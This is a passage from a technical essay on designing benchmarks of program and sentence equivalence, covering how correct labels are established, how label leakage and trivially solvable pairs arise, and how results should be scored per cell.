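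One of their examples draws a row of pixels from the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal. For each pixel, both programs start `x` and `y` at 0 and update them repeatedly, but the original resets them at the end of a pixel and the optimised version at the start of the next. Both GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus 5.5 correctly said that the programs were equivalent, but Opus wrongly claimed in its explanation that `x` and `y` match every time the loop moves to a new pixel. In one run, the original had reset them to 0 and 0 while the optimised version still held 5 and 0. GPT-6.1-Sol avoided the false claim but never said how the two programs' values relate between the resets. When Opus had to write a checkable proof, it supplied the missing relation, with separate cases for before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last.

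The share of proofs that passed on the first attempt ranged from 36% to 94% across the models. With feedback from the checkers, the overall share rose from 56.4% to 80%, and GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus 5.5 both exceeded 97%. These two models can therefore justify nearly all the equivalences in this set, at least when a checker points out their mistakes. The set has no inequivalent pairs, so it doesn't test whether the models would also catch a small fault. For inequivalent pairs, a designer could ask for an input on which the two programs give different outputs, then check the answer automatically by running both programs.

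*OEIS-Equiv* (2026) also requires proofs. It pairs programs that generate number sequences, such as those in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, with programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote from the encyclopedia's descriptions of the same sequences. The researchers tested three general reasoning models and three specialised theorem provers without giving them feedback from a checker. For most of the tasks that a one-line script of standard proof steps can solve, none of the six found a proof. Wang's team reports 97%, but the two studies differ in feedback, proof format and choice of models, any of which may explain the contrast.

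## Establishing the correct labels

Conflicting pairs are harder to label correctly than agreeing pairs. Two unrelated programs give different outputs on almost any input, and a renamed copy behaves like its original. But when two programs differ by one character, the difference may affect only a few unusual inputs, or none. When two programs use different algorithms, labeling them equivalent requires showing that they agree on every input, including untested ones.

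Choosing items because models fail on them makes wrong labels more common, since a right answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures difficult for image-recognition models. For the five most accurate of 103 models, 42% to 48% of the recorded errors were on pictures that the study's checks flagged as mislabelled.

### Why no algorithm can label every pair

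Suppose a tool could tell, for any two programs, whether they are equivalent. Take any program `p` and write these two functions:

```python
def first():
    p()
    return 1

def second():
    return 1
```

If `p` finishes, both functions return 1. If `p` runs forever, `first` never returns. We could therefore use the tool's answer to determine whether `p` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the tool can't exist.

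An "inequivalent" label is easier to establish than an "equivalent" one. If two programs always finish, a computer can run both on one input after another, and if they differ anywhere, it will eventually reach an input that shows it. If they never differ and there are infinitely many inputs, the search never ends. Even a finite set of inputs can be too large to test exhaustively. An assembly function that takes one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. So an "equivalent" label usually needs a proof, like the one for the plus loop and the formula.

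### Deciding what "equivalent" means

A label is correct only relative to a definition, and EquiBench uses four:

| Programs | What must match | A difference that doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| C programs with code removed | Internal state at all corresponding points | The missing code, if it had no effect |
| CUDA programs | Mathematical output | Rounding errors |
| Assembly programs | The registers that hold the result | Other registers and memory |
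| Contest solutions | Output on every input the problem allows | Behaviour on other inputs |

EquiBench labels its C pair with the two pointers inequivalent, though the label would change under a definition that compares only outputs. The two programs end with different values of `c`, but neither prints it, and both return 0.

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of contest solutions that add up the first n digits after the decimal point of a divided by b. One uses exact long division, and the other reads the digits from Python's floating-point quotient. For a = 10, b = 3 and n = 16, the exact program adds sixteen 3s and prints 48. Python stores 10/3 as 3.3333333333333335, so the other program prints 50. The programs are not equivalent under the contest definition, but a definition that ignored rounding errors would not count this difference.

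Kachroo and colleagues recommend deciding four things before comparing verdicts: which inputs count, which effects count (such as returned values, error messages or changed files), what to assume about outside software, and how to treat programs that run too long. Otherwise people can change the definition afterwards to explain away a disagreement.

*Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) describes two programs that count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. One converts the whole text to lower case, which turns "ΣΣ" into "σς" because the Greek letter has a special form at the end of a word. The other converts one letter at a time and gets "σσ", so the programs can return different counts. Allamanis and Yin suggest the difference may be irrelevant in a student exercise but important in software used in several countries.

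Logical equivalence is too loose a test of whether two formal mathematical statements have the same meaning. Two statements are logically equivalent if each implies the other, and any two proved theorems meet that condition, because a prover can prove each without using the other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that this standard makes "5 is prime" equivalent to "the square root of 2 is irrational". They instead count two statements as equivalent only if a chain of permitted rewriting steps leads from each to the other.

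They also corrected the labels on 1,303 pairs from a public test set, which reduced the number of equivalent pairs from 471 to 369. Their search program accepted 242 pairs, all correctly under both sets of labels. The correction alone raised the share of equivalent pairs it found from 51.4% to 65.6%.

### Four sources of labels

For programs, the sources below run from most to least reliable as evidence of equivalence:

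| Source | Evidence for "equivalent" | Evidence for "inequivalent" |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checked by a verifier | Conclusive, if the verifier and the definition are right | A failed proof attempt shows nothing |
| Construction by an edit | As reliable as the tool that made the edit | Weak, because the edit may change nothing |
| Tests | Incomplete, because tests cover only some inputs | One different output is conclusive |
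| Human judgement | An opinion, which may miss rare inputs | Conclusive only if the person supplies an input that shows the difference |

If an independent checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it. Wang and colleagues add that their method is sound only if the rules for each language and the solver behind the checker are sound.

Labels should come from a source independent of the systems under test. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) covers programs for industrial controllers. Of its 83 program variants, 18 have labels that rest on agreement between verification tools, and one of those tools is also the baseline that the benchmark evaluates. The benchmark therefore requires every "safe" label to have other support, such as how the program was built or a checker of a different design.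 A benchmark that took its labels from a language model would need the same precaution, or it would reward models that make the same mistakes as the labeler.

### Edits that change nothing

Small edits intended to break a program sometimes leave its behaviour unchanged. This function returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

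Changing `>` to `>=` has no effect, because the two versions take different branches only when a and b are equal, and then either answer is right. Software engineers call the edited copy an *equivalent mutant*. They make mutants to check whether a program's tests detect deliberate faults, but no test can detect a mutant that has no fault. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent. A benchmark that labelled every such edit "inequivalent" could have many wrong labels in its similar, inequivalent cell.

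Automatic detectors of equivalent mutants aren't accurate enough to fix this. Shu and colleagues compared them on 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs, using half for training and half for testing. One traditional method compiles the original and the mutant and checks whether the machine code is identical. Its best version reached an F1 score of 50.8% on Java (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 100% is perfect). Detectors that used code-reading language models without training them further reached 81.9% on Java and 75.2% on C. Further training improved the best results. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and in *SWE-ABS* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 mutants.

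A safer method is to keep an edit as "inequivalent" only if the original and edited programs behave differently on some input, as Oza and colleagues did for CETBench. Saghatchian and colleagues did the same for SCRBench, after adding an edge-case test to each of eight programs that lacked one. They discarded meaning-changing edits that the tests didn't confirm, since those edits might have touched only code that the tests never ran. This avoids wrong labels, but it also removes the subtlest real faults, so the remaining faults are easier to find than a typical one.

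### What tests miss

Equivalence labels that rest on passing tests have the opposite problem, because a faulty program may pass. Allamanis and Yin built a tool called ProbeGen to measure how often this happens. A language model reads two programs and writes inputs that might make them behave differently. ProbeGen runs both programs on these inputs and shows the model the outputs. If the outputs match, the model tries again. ProbeGen calls the model at most 21 times per pair.

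They applied it to about 10,000 solutions that language models had written for LBPP, a set of Python problems with tests and reference solutions. Of the solutions that passed the tests, 24.3% behaved differently from the reference in a way that seemed important. This figure excludes differences that a second model judged irrelevant, such as a list in another order when the problem didn't specify one. Without that filter, the share would have been 43.1%. Two people checked a sample of the remaining cases and judged 77.1% to be real differences, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%.

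That figure may be higher than for ordinary code, because the researchers wanted varied mistakes and told some models to write as a "careless" or "tired" programmer. In some cases, ProbeGen found no differences but the original tests did.

Stronger tests can also change rankings. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to score coding agents on repairs to real software. When *SWE-ABS* added tougher tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and its rank fell from first to fifth.

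EquiBench relies on tests for its contest categories. A rejected submission failed a test, which is good evidence that it differs from an accepted one. But the benchmark treats any two accepted submissions as equivalent, and Wei and colleagues warned that some might contain errors. Kachroo and colleagues checked all 1,200 contest pairs with a tool that uses Claude Opus 4.6 to propose revealing inputs, then ran both programs on them. They found a differing output for 216 pairs that the benchmark labels "equivalent":

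| Category | Pairs labelled "equivalent" | Refuted by running the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Contest submissions | 200 | 111 |
| Contest submissions, renamed | 200 | 105 |
| Renaming | 200 | 0 |

The pattern fits the ranking of label sources, because renaming preserves behaviour by construction, while labels in the other two categories depend on contest tests. In one refuted pair, a solution checked only how often each number appeared in a list and ignored which numbers they were, so it printed 4 instead of 0 for the list 0, 0, 2, 2.

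The count depends on which inputs the problems allow. If it is right, a model that reasoned perfectly would disagree with 111 of the 400 labels for contest submission pairs and score only 72%. OpenAI's o4-mini matched 356 labels, or 89.0%. At most 289 of those matches can come from the other pairs, so it must have called at least 67 of the refuted pairs equivalent. It may have missed the faults or treated two programs as equivalent because they were written to solve the same problem.

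### The effect of 5% wrong labels

Wrong labels are most harmful when they match the answers a model would give by judging surface similarity alone. Suppose a benchmark has 50 pairs in each of the four cells, and 10 of the similar, inequivalent pairs contain a subtle bug that the tests miss. The designer would then mislabel those 10 pairs, or 5% of the benchmark, as "equivalent".

The guesser, which calls similar pairs equivalent, is marked right on those 10 pairs, so its score rises from 100 correct answers to 110. A perfect reasoner finds the bugs and is marked wrong on the same 10 pairs, so its score falls from 200 to 190. The table compares the effect of these errors with that of 5% of labels being wrong at random. The middle row shows a model that understands half the pairs and follows similarity on the rest.

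| Model | All labels correct | 5% wrong, all hidden bugs in similar pairs | 5% wrong at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface guesser | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Understands half | 75% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Perfect reasoner | 100% | 95% | 95% |

If a model understands a share r of the pairs and follows similarity on the rest, the hidden bugs change its expected score from 0.5 + 0.5r to 0.55 + 0.4r. They therefore reduce the expected difference between any two such models by a fifth, twice as much as the same number of random errors would.

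With these labelling errors, the perfect reasoner still correctly classifies every pair the benchmark records as conflicting, but only 100 of the 110 it records as agreeing (91%). If a strong model also does worse on agreeing pairs than on conflicting ones, that is a reason to check the labels of the similar pairs.

### BigCloneBench

Poor labels can mislead a whole field of research. BigCloneBench is a collection of more than eight million pairs of Java methods labelled as clones, and many researchers used it to train and test tools that detect programs with the same behaviour. People judged single methods rather than pairs. For each of 43 tasks, such as "copies a file", they marked the methods that performed the task, even if it was only a small part of what the method did. The makers then labelled any two methods marked for the same task as clones. For copying files, 3,090 methods gave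 4,772,505 pairs. One of these pairs matches a three-line method that only copies a file with a 762-line method that copies a file among other things.

In *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2022) inspected a sample of the labeled clone pairs that look least alike and found that 86% weren't clones. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), they checked a larger sample of 406 such pairs and rejected 379 (93%). Such pairs make up 95% of those that BigCloneBench labels as clones. They also found 139 papers whose results are in doubt because of the wrong labels, many of which reported scores above 90%. The detectors had probably learned features of the dataset, such as which task a method belonged to.

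The two researchers applied a stricter standard than the original judges by asking whether both methods had the same main purpose. They still consider the collection suitable for its intended use, testing tools that find copied text.

Even with that standard, the two disagreed on 42 of the 406 pairs. Agreement on the other 90% sounds high, but both rejected nearly everything, so chance alone would have produced about 80%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

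κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators' agreement was about 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, they accepted only 4 of the 42 disputed pairs. They then had GPT-4o label all 406 pairs, and its labels differed from theirs on 12. They kept their own label on ten of these and changed it on two, one of them because GPT-4o's output identified a logical error in a palindrome checker that both annotators had missed.

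### When people disagree about sentences

Sentence meaning can't be checked the way code can be checked by running it, so human judgement is usually the only source of labels. Raters can disagree because one of them was careless or because they understand "same meaning" differently. A reader of news summaries might accept "half the songs" for "more than half of the songs", while a lawyer might not. Adding raters helps only with carelessness. If each of five raters makes a mistake on 10% of pairs, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong on about 0.9% of pairs. But when a pair misleads most readers in the same way, as the PAWS questions about 20th-century and 21st-century music did, the majority label will be wrong too.

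The four-out-of-five rule in PAWS removes many doubtful labels, but it may also remove difficult pairs that have a clear answer, so the remaining set could be easier than the full task. A designer can instead publish the votes and report scores with and without the disputed pairs.

Raters can also look for a situation in which one sentence is true and the other false. If a band played exactly half the songs, "The band played half the songs" is true and "The band played more than half of the songs" is false. Asking separately whether each sentence follows from the other also helps, because a rater who considers only whether the sentences are alike can easily miss that one implies the other but not the reverse.

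### Auditing the labels

Designers can check sentence and program labels in much the same way:

1. Write down the definition, with rulings on borderline cases such as rounding, list order or "half" against "more than half".
2. Draw pairs at random from each of the four cells, because an overall error rate can hide a bad cell.
3. Have two people label them without seeing the recorded label or each other's answers, then calculate kappa.
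4. For each disagreement, look for an input or a situation that separates the two items.
5. Correct the label, or remove the pair if the definition doesn't settle it.

Sixty pairs per cell are enough to detect a serious problem. If 5% of the labels in a cell were wrong, the chance of finding no errors among 60 random pairs would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

Models can help by flagging suspicious pairs, as they did for Kachroo and colleagues, but designers shouldn't check only the pairs where a model disagrees with the label. Correcting only those can raise that model's score but never lower it, and it misses the wrong labels that the model agrees with. Kachroo and colleagues ran programs only for the pairs their tool had flagged, so the 216 wrong labels they found are a minimum.

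## Label leakage and trivially solvable pairs

*Label leakage* is information in the test items that reveals the label without the comparison the test asks for. It can make a pair a bad test even when the pair's label is correct. Suppose people write the inequivalent sentences for a benchmark, mostly by adding "not" to the original sentence. A model could then find most of the inequivalent pairs by looking for "not" in the second sentence, without reading the first.

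Leakage differs from *contamination*, where a model has seen the test items during training, and from the similarity shortcut:

| Problem | What a model can use | How to expose it | Would new items made the same way help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label leakage | A clue inside the items | Hide the text that the comparison needs | No |
| Contamination | Memory of the items | Compare with items written after training | Yes |
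| Similarity shortcut | How alike the two items look | Compare agreeing and conflicting pairs | No |

In one kind of coding test, a model reads a bug report and must find the file that needs fixing. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compares 199 reports from a benchmark with 199 control reports. The name or path of the right file appeared word for word in 31.7% of the benchmark's reports and 28.6% of the controls. Because the two rates are close, these clues probably come from the way people write bug reports, and new reports would contain them too.

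### Leakage from a single item

To build SNLI, a dataset of inference pairs, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and had them write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It got 67.0% of the labels right on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI, which has more varied texts, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

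The workers' habits explain this. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, workers wrote that at least three people are there (true), that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family (possible), and that she is not taking money for them (false). Across the dataset, true sentences tend to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", possible ones add reasons or adjectives, and false ones contain words such as "nobody" and "no". Length is also a clue, since about half the sentences with 12 or more words are labeled possible. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since they included "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field.

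Gururangan's team then split the SNLI test set by whether the classifier that had not seen the captions got each pair right. Of three inference models that saw both sentences, the best scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier had solved and 72.7% on the rest. Much of its overall score of 86.5% therefore came from pairs that could be solved without the caption.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the experiment on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common answer on six. On one of them, a model that saw only one sentence of each pair scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that saw both. The largest gains came on SNLI and MNLI, where people had written sentences on request. Automatic edits can also leak the label. In another of the ten datasets, a program replaced one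 word in a sentence to make a pair that doesn't match, turning "That is the way the system works" into "That is the way the system creations". A model can reject the second sentence for its grammar alone.

Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't prevent label leakage. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test hypotheses and 88% of those GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same cues to the label as the crowd workers' hypotheses, in a stronger form.

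Sometimes the text contains the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines tests built from court records and finds that keyword search accounts for most of the performance on the parts that looked easiest. Hiding the names of the labels lowered the scores of eight out of nine models by up to 48 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 4. No model led in more than one part of the benchmark when the names were visible, but one model led in both of the masked parts that had a leader, so the leak had also concealed differences between models.

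### Leakage from sampling

The way a designer selects pairs can reveal the label even if every sentence looks innocent. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (a different Zhang from the one behind PAWS), tried to label Quora question pairs without reading the questions. Their classifier used just three numbers:

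- how often the first question occurs in the dataset
- how often the second question occurs
- how many other questions form a pair with each of the two

One model got 79.6% right on a test set with equal numbers of each label. A neural network that read the questions got 82.6%, and a classifier that used 15 features of the text, such as word overlap and difference in length, got only 68.2%.

In Quora's dataset of question pairs, a pair is usually a duplicate if both questions occur often, and usually isn't if one is common and the other rare. The likely cause is that Quora's first sample had too many duplicates, so Quora added pairs of related questions that weren't duplicates. Many of those questions may occur only once or twice in the dataset.

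A model that sees one pair at a time can't count questions across the dataset, but it can learn in training how a question's frequency relates to its label. Zhang and Bai's team trained a neural network on the Quora pairs and then paired each of 517,970 questions with itself. All these pairs are duplicates, yet the network gave lower duplicate scores to questions that had occurred only once in training. A model that never trained on the Quora pairs wouldn't have this bias.

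To correct for the leak, the team weighted the pairs. If both labels should be equally common, each pair gets this weight:

w = 1 / P(label | sampling features)

Suppose 80 out of 100 pairs with frequent questions are duplicates. Each duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the other 20 pairs gets 1/0.2 = 5, so both groups have a total weight of 100 and the frequency no longer predicts the label. The method assumes the chosen features fully describe how the sampling worked. It also magnifies the effect of wrong labels, since a mislabelled pair with a weight of 5 counts as much as four with a weight of 1.25. Designers of a new set can avoid weights by using each sentence or program equally often under both labels.

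A convention for assigning labels can also leak the answer. Some benchmarks test whether a model can find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in τ-bench, a set of tasks for such agents, replaying the attempt could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In the other failures, the recorded answer was usually the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picked the last step was nearly always right. When the researchers scored only the failures with a verified step, rules based on position did little better than chance.

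### Traces of the generator

Wrong answers generated by a program may look wrong even without the question. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found this in tests where a model must choose between a correct caption for an image and an altered one. Earlier tests used wrong captions made by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, which produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse."

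Hsieh's team gave two text-only models the captions without the images. One model rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other checks its grammar. Choosing the higher-rated caption beat all 17 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on nine of the ten tasks the team examined.

They built a replacement in three steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical.
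2. People removed any new caption that still fitted the image.
3. A program balanced the captions using the ratings of both text-only models.

In the third step, the program calculated how much higher each text-only model rated the correct caption than the wrong one, and placed each pair on a grid according to the two differences. It then kept equal numbers of pairs from each square and its mirror image, where the differences are equally large but favour the opposite caption. For example, if one square held 700 pairs and its mirror image held 300, it would keep 300 from each. On the finished set of 7,512 items, the plausibility model scored just over 49% and the grammar model 50%.

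The leak also exaggerated the benefits of a training method. Training CLIP to reject captions with a replaced word raised its score on a test of the old kind from 77.1% to 94.5%, close to the human score of 95.3%. On SugarCrepe's replaced-word captions, the same training raised its score only from 84.8% to 88.3%. The model had probably learned to recognise the flaws in the old wrong captions.

Balancing removes only the clues that the two text-only models can detect. SugarCrepe's correct captions come from people and its wrong ones from ChatGPT, so a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style might still beat chance. Using the same writer or tool for both labels is safer, as PAWS does by including back-translated sentences in both paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs.

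### Edits that always have the same label

In SeqCoBench, each type of edit always has the same label, and Maveli and colleagues usually broke a program by flipping one operator or constant. A rule that never works out what either program does could therefore label most pairs of this kind:

```python
def guess(a, b):               # a and b are lists of tokens
    if jaccard(a, b) < 0.5:
        return "inequivalent"  # unrelated programs
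    if edits(a, b) == 1:
        return "inequivalent"  # one operator or constant flipped
    return "equivalent"        # renamed, padded or rewritten copy
```

Here `edits` is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one program into the other. For the minus loop it is 1, so the rule labels the pair inequivalent. Renaming `s` in the plus loop changes four tokens, and turning `a > b` into `b < a` changes three, so the rule labels both copies equivalent. The `while` version of the plus loop has a Jaccard similarity of 0.63 with the original and differs by many tokens, so the rule labels it equivalent too. The rule would wrongly label the formula inequivalent, because its similarity is 0.35, but SeqCoBench has no such pairs. Very short unrelated programs share a lot of punctuation, so a designer would have to tune the 0.5 threshold to the data.

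Saghatchian and colleagues chained up to five edits in SCRBench, which defeats a rule that counts tokens. But their four breaking edits always break the program, and their five preserving edits never do. A rule could ignore new names and added statements and check only whether an operator, an `and` or `or`, or a truth value was flipped, allowing for swapped operands. The researchers kept only the flips that tests confirmed as harmful, which made both the labels and this clue reliable. The strongest models' near-perfect scores on this task could therefore come from noticing a flip without working out its effect.

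Oza and colleagues reduced this leak in CETBench, where each type of edit appears under both labels. Someone who sees that a `for` loop has become a `while` loop still has to check the counter. The number of edits doesn't reveal the label either, because the generator picks it at random before deciding whether the edited program should behave the same. A sequence that breaks a program can also include harmless edits. Some clues remain, such as undefined names left by careless renaming.

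A designer can go further and use the same edit for both labels, so that its effect depends only on the context. Swapping the operands in the plus loop turns `s + i` into `i + s` and doesn't change the result. In the minus loop, it turns `s - i` into `i - s`, and the result for n = 4 changes from −6 to 2. A classifier could still learn that swaps around a plus sign are safe, but that is a fact about what the program does. Changing `>` to `>=` is also harmless in a function that returns the larger of two numbers, but it breaks one that counts how many numbers exceed a limit.

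### Trivially solvable pairs

A *trivially solvable pair* has a correct label and may contain no leak, but almost any method gets it right, so it tells models apart poorly. Program benchmarks contain two common kinds, unrelated programs labelled "inequivalent" and renamed copies labelled "equivalent":

| Source | Pairs | Evidence that they are easy |
|---|---|---|
| SeqCoBench, unrelated programs | 1,705 of 4,415 | The easiest inequivalent type for the methods tested |
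| EquiBench, different CUDA calculations | 200 of 2,400 | High accuracy in the four models examined most closely |
| CETBench, solutions to different problems | 400 of 4,800 | GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1 all scored 100% |
| EquiBench, renamed copies | 200 of 2,400 | Mistral 7B scored 99.0% and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B 99.5% |

Trivially solvable pairs raise every model's score and shrink the gaps between models. If they make up 40% of a benchmark, models that score 60% and 90% on the rest will score 76% and 94% overall.

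When half the pairs in a benchmark are easy, the average score can also hide a failure on the hard half. In EquiBench, Wei and colleagues found that models were accurate on the inequivalent CUDA pairs, which come from different calculations, but much less accurate on the equivalent ones, which a compiler had heavily restructured. The models tended to judge two programs inequivalent whenever they looked different. The low average doesn't reveal how much of the category's difficulty lies in the equivalent pairs.

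Easy pairs are still useful as controls. A model that fails them may have misunderstood the instructions, or the software that reads its answers may be faulty. DeepSeek-Coder called nearly every CETBench pair equivalent, so it got only 2.5% of the pairs of solutions to different problems right. When Oza's team ran it on EquiBench, it called nearly everything inequivalent, so it got only 2.0% of the renamed copies right. Readers need to know this to interpret its answers on harder pairs. A benchmark needs both equivalent and inequivalent controls, because a model that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score on one kind.

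Controls work best as a small group with a separate score. Saghatchian's team left SeqCoBench's unrelated programs out of SCRBench altogether, because such pairs don't test reasoning about individual edits. That suits their purpose, but a decoupled set still needs some pairs that are dissimilar and inequivalent. A designer can make these harder by choosing programs with related jobs. For example, this function adds up the squares of the whole numbers below n:

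```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n - 1) * (2 * n - 1) // 6
```

This formula looks nothing like the plus loop, which adds up the numbers themselves, and a model has to do some algebra or try an input to see that the two differ. For n = 4, the loop returns 6 and the formula returns 14.

### Four checks before release

Most of these problems show up when a designer tries to predict the labels without comparing meanings. The checks go in this order:

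1. **Partial-input baseline.** Train a classifier on only the first item of each pair, then train another on only the second.
2. **Similarity-only classifier.** Replace each pair with its similarity scores and difference in length, and train a classifier on those numbers.
3. **Edit-type classifier.** Use only the record of how each pair came about, including the type and number of edits, the tool and the source of each item.
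4. **Split by source item.** Keep all pairs that come from the same sentence or program on the same side of the line between training and test data, and repeat the first three checks.

If half the pairs have each label, every classifier should score about 50% on pairs it hasn't seen. With 1,000 such pairs, the standard deviation from chance is about 1.6 points, so a score of 55% is strong evidence of a leak. If the labels are unequal, the baseline is the share of pairs with the more common label.

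Partial-input classifiers should be strong, since a weak one can miss part of the leak. On SNLI, the word-based classifier from Gururangan's team predicted 67.0% of the labels correctly, the neural network used by Poliak's team 69.0%, and later BERT classifiers 70% to 72%. The edit-type check would reveal the leak in SeqCoBench, because a table listing each type of edit and its usual label would get every test pair right. However, the record of edits can include information that a model doesn't see, so a high score on this check should be followed by a test with another classifier that uses only the visible differences between the two texts.

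Splitting by source matters because a classifier can otherwise memorize a sentence together with its label. For this reason, Maveli's team kept programs derived from the same original in the same part of SeqCoBench. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) shows the effect in medical images, where one model scored 3 to 8 points higher on test slides that overlapped with its training data than on clean slides. There were too few clean slides to measure the gap precisely.

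A high score on one of these checks shows that a clue exists, but not that a particular model uses it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. To test this, researchers can keep the sentence that contains the clue and change the other one so that the correct answer changes. A model that relies on the clue will tend to repeat its old answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses such tests for inference models. Masking the clue, as in the court-record tests, is often simpler.

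### Adversarial filtering

Once designers find a leak, they can delete the items that a classifier solves too easily. The makers of *WinoGrande* (2019), the large successor to the Winograd schemas, did this with an algorithm called AFLite. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes how it works:

1. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model turns each sentence into a list of numbers.
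2. Many simple linear classifiers each train on a different random part of the data.
3. The program finds the sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers get right and discards the easiest of them.
4. The process repeats on what remains.

It reduced about 44,000 sentences to 12,282.

The filter removes examples that are easy to solve from RoBERTa's representations of the sentences, so the examples that remain depend on that model. Within a few years one system had reached 91.2% on the filtered set, which Kocijan and colleagues attribute to something other than progress in common sense. The SWAG benchmark has the same weakness. Its wrong answers were chosen to fool a group of simple classifiers, and BERT, a much stronger model, then solved it easily.

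Filtering can also undo other safeguards. AFLite often deleted only one of the twin sentences in a pair, and Kocijan's team found that slightly more than half of the remaining questions had lost their twin. Clues that had cancelled out between the twins could then predict the label.

Deleting easy items can create a new leak. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of the word "no", which usually signals a false sentence in SNLI. If a designer deletes every false sentence that contains it, "no" will appear only in true or possible sentences, so it will signal that a sentence isn't false. They recommend balancing such words across labels instead. SugarCrepe's mirrored grid does this by keeping as many pairs that the text-only models get right as pairs they get wrong. Deleting every pair those models got right would have let a rule that picks the *less* plausible caption score 100%.

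Deleting pairs can also change what a test covers. The audit of bug reports removed every matched pair in which either report named the right file, which was 49.2% of the pairs. The benchmark reports it kept averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those it removed. Scores on the remaining reports therefore measure performance on shorter reports that don't name the right file, which may differ from performance on bug reports in general.

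### What a clean result can miss

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can pass a partial-input check and still be trivial. They hid a code letter in each sentence of an inference pair, so that the two letters together gave the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
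| **A in the premise** | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
| **C in the premise** | Contradicted | Entailed | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradicted | Entailed |

Every letter occurs equally often with every label, so a classifier that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance. But the two letters together determine the label, so a classifier that sees both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

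Real datasets contain weaker versions of this. Feng's team gave a BERT classifier the last noun of each SNLI caption along with the hypothesis, which raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. With the extra word, the classifier solved 15% of the pairs it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. In one of them, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." In similar training examples, children near cameras were smiling, so the classifier could guess a contradiction without knowing what the boy in this caption was doing.

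Program pairs could leak their labels in the same way through layout. Suppose the two programs in every equivalent pair are both indented with tabs or both with spaces, while in every inequivalent pair one uses tabs and the other spaces. Neither program alone reveals the label, and a similarity score that ignores whitespace, as Moss does, would miss the clue too. Printing every program in one standard format would remove it.

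Developers still read too much into failed baselines. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored between 21% and 29% when they saw only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple clues and requires reasoning about both sentences. The low scores make an obvious clue in the hypotheses less likely, but they can't rule out one that depends on words from both sentences. And if the models weren't trained on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, they could not have learned which words go with which label in that dataset. A classifier trained on part of the dataset would be a stronger check.

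## Scoring the pairs

A benchmark with the same number of pairs in each of the four cells can separate understanding from surface matching, but a single accuracy figure throws that information away. These four invented models all score 75% on such a benchmark:

| What the model does when it can't tell | Similar, equivalent | Similar, inequivalent | Dissimilar, equivalent | Dissimilar, inequivalent |
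|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by appearance | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Answers "inequivalent" | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Guesses, but only on dissimilar pairs | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses, equally often in every cell | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The least a benchmark should report is therefore the accuracy in each cell, with the number of pairs behind it.

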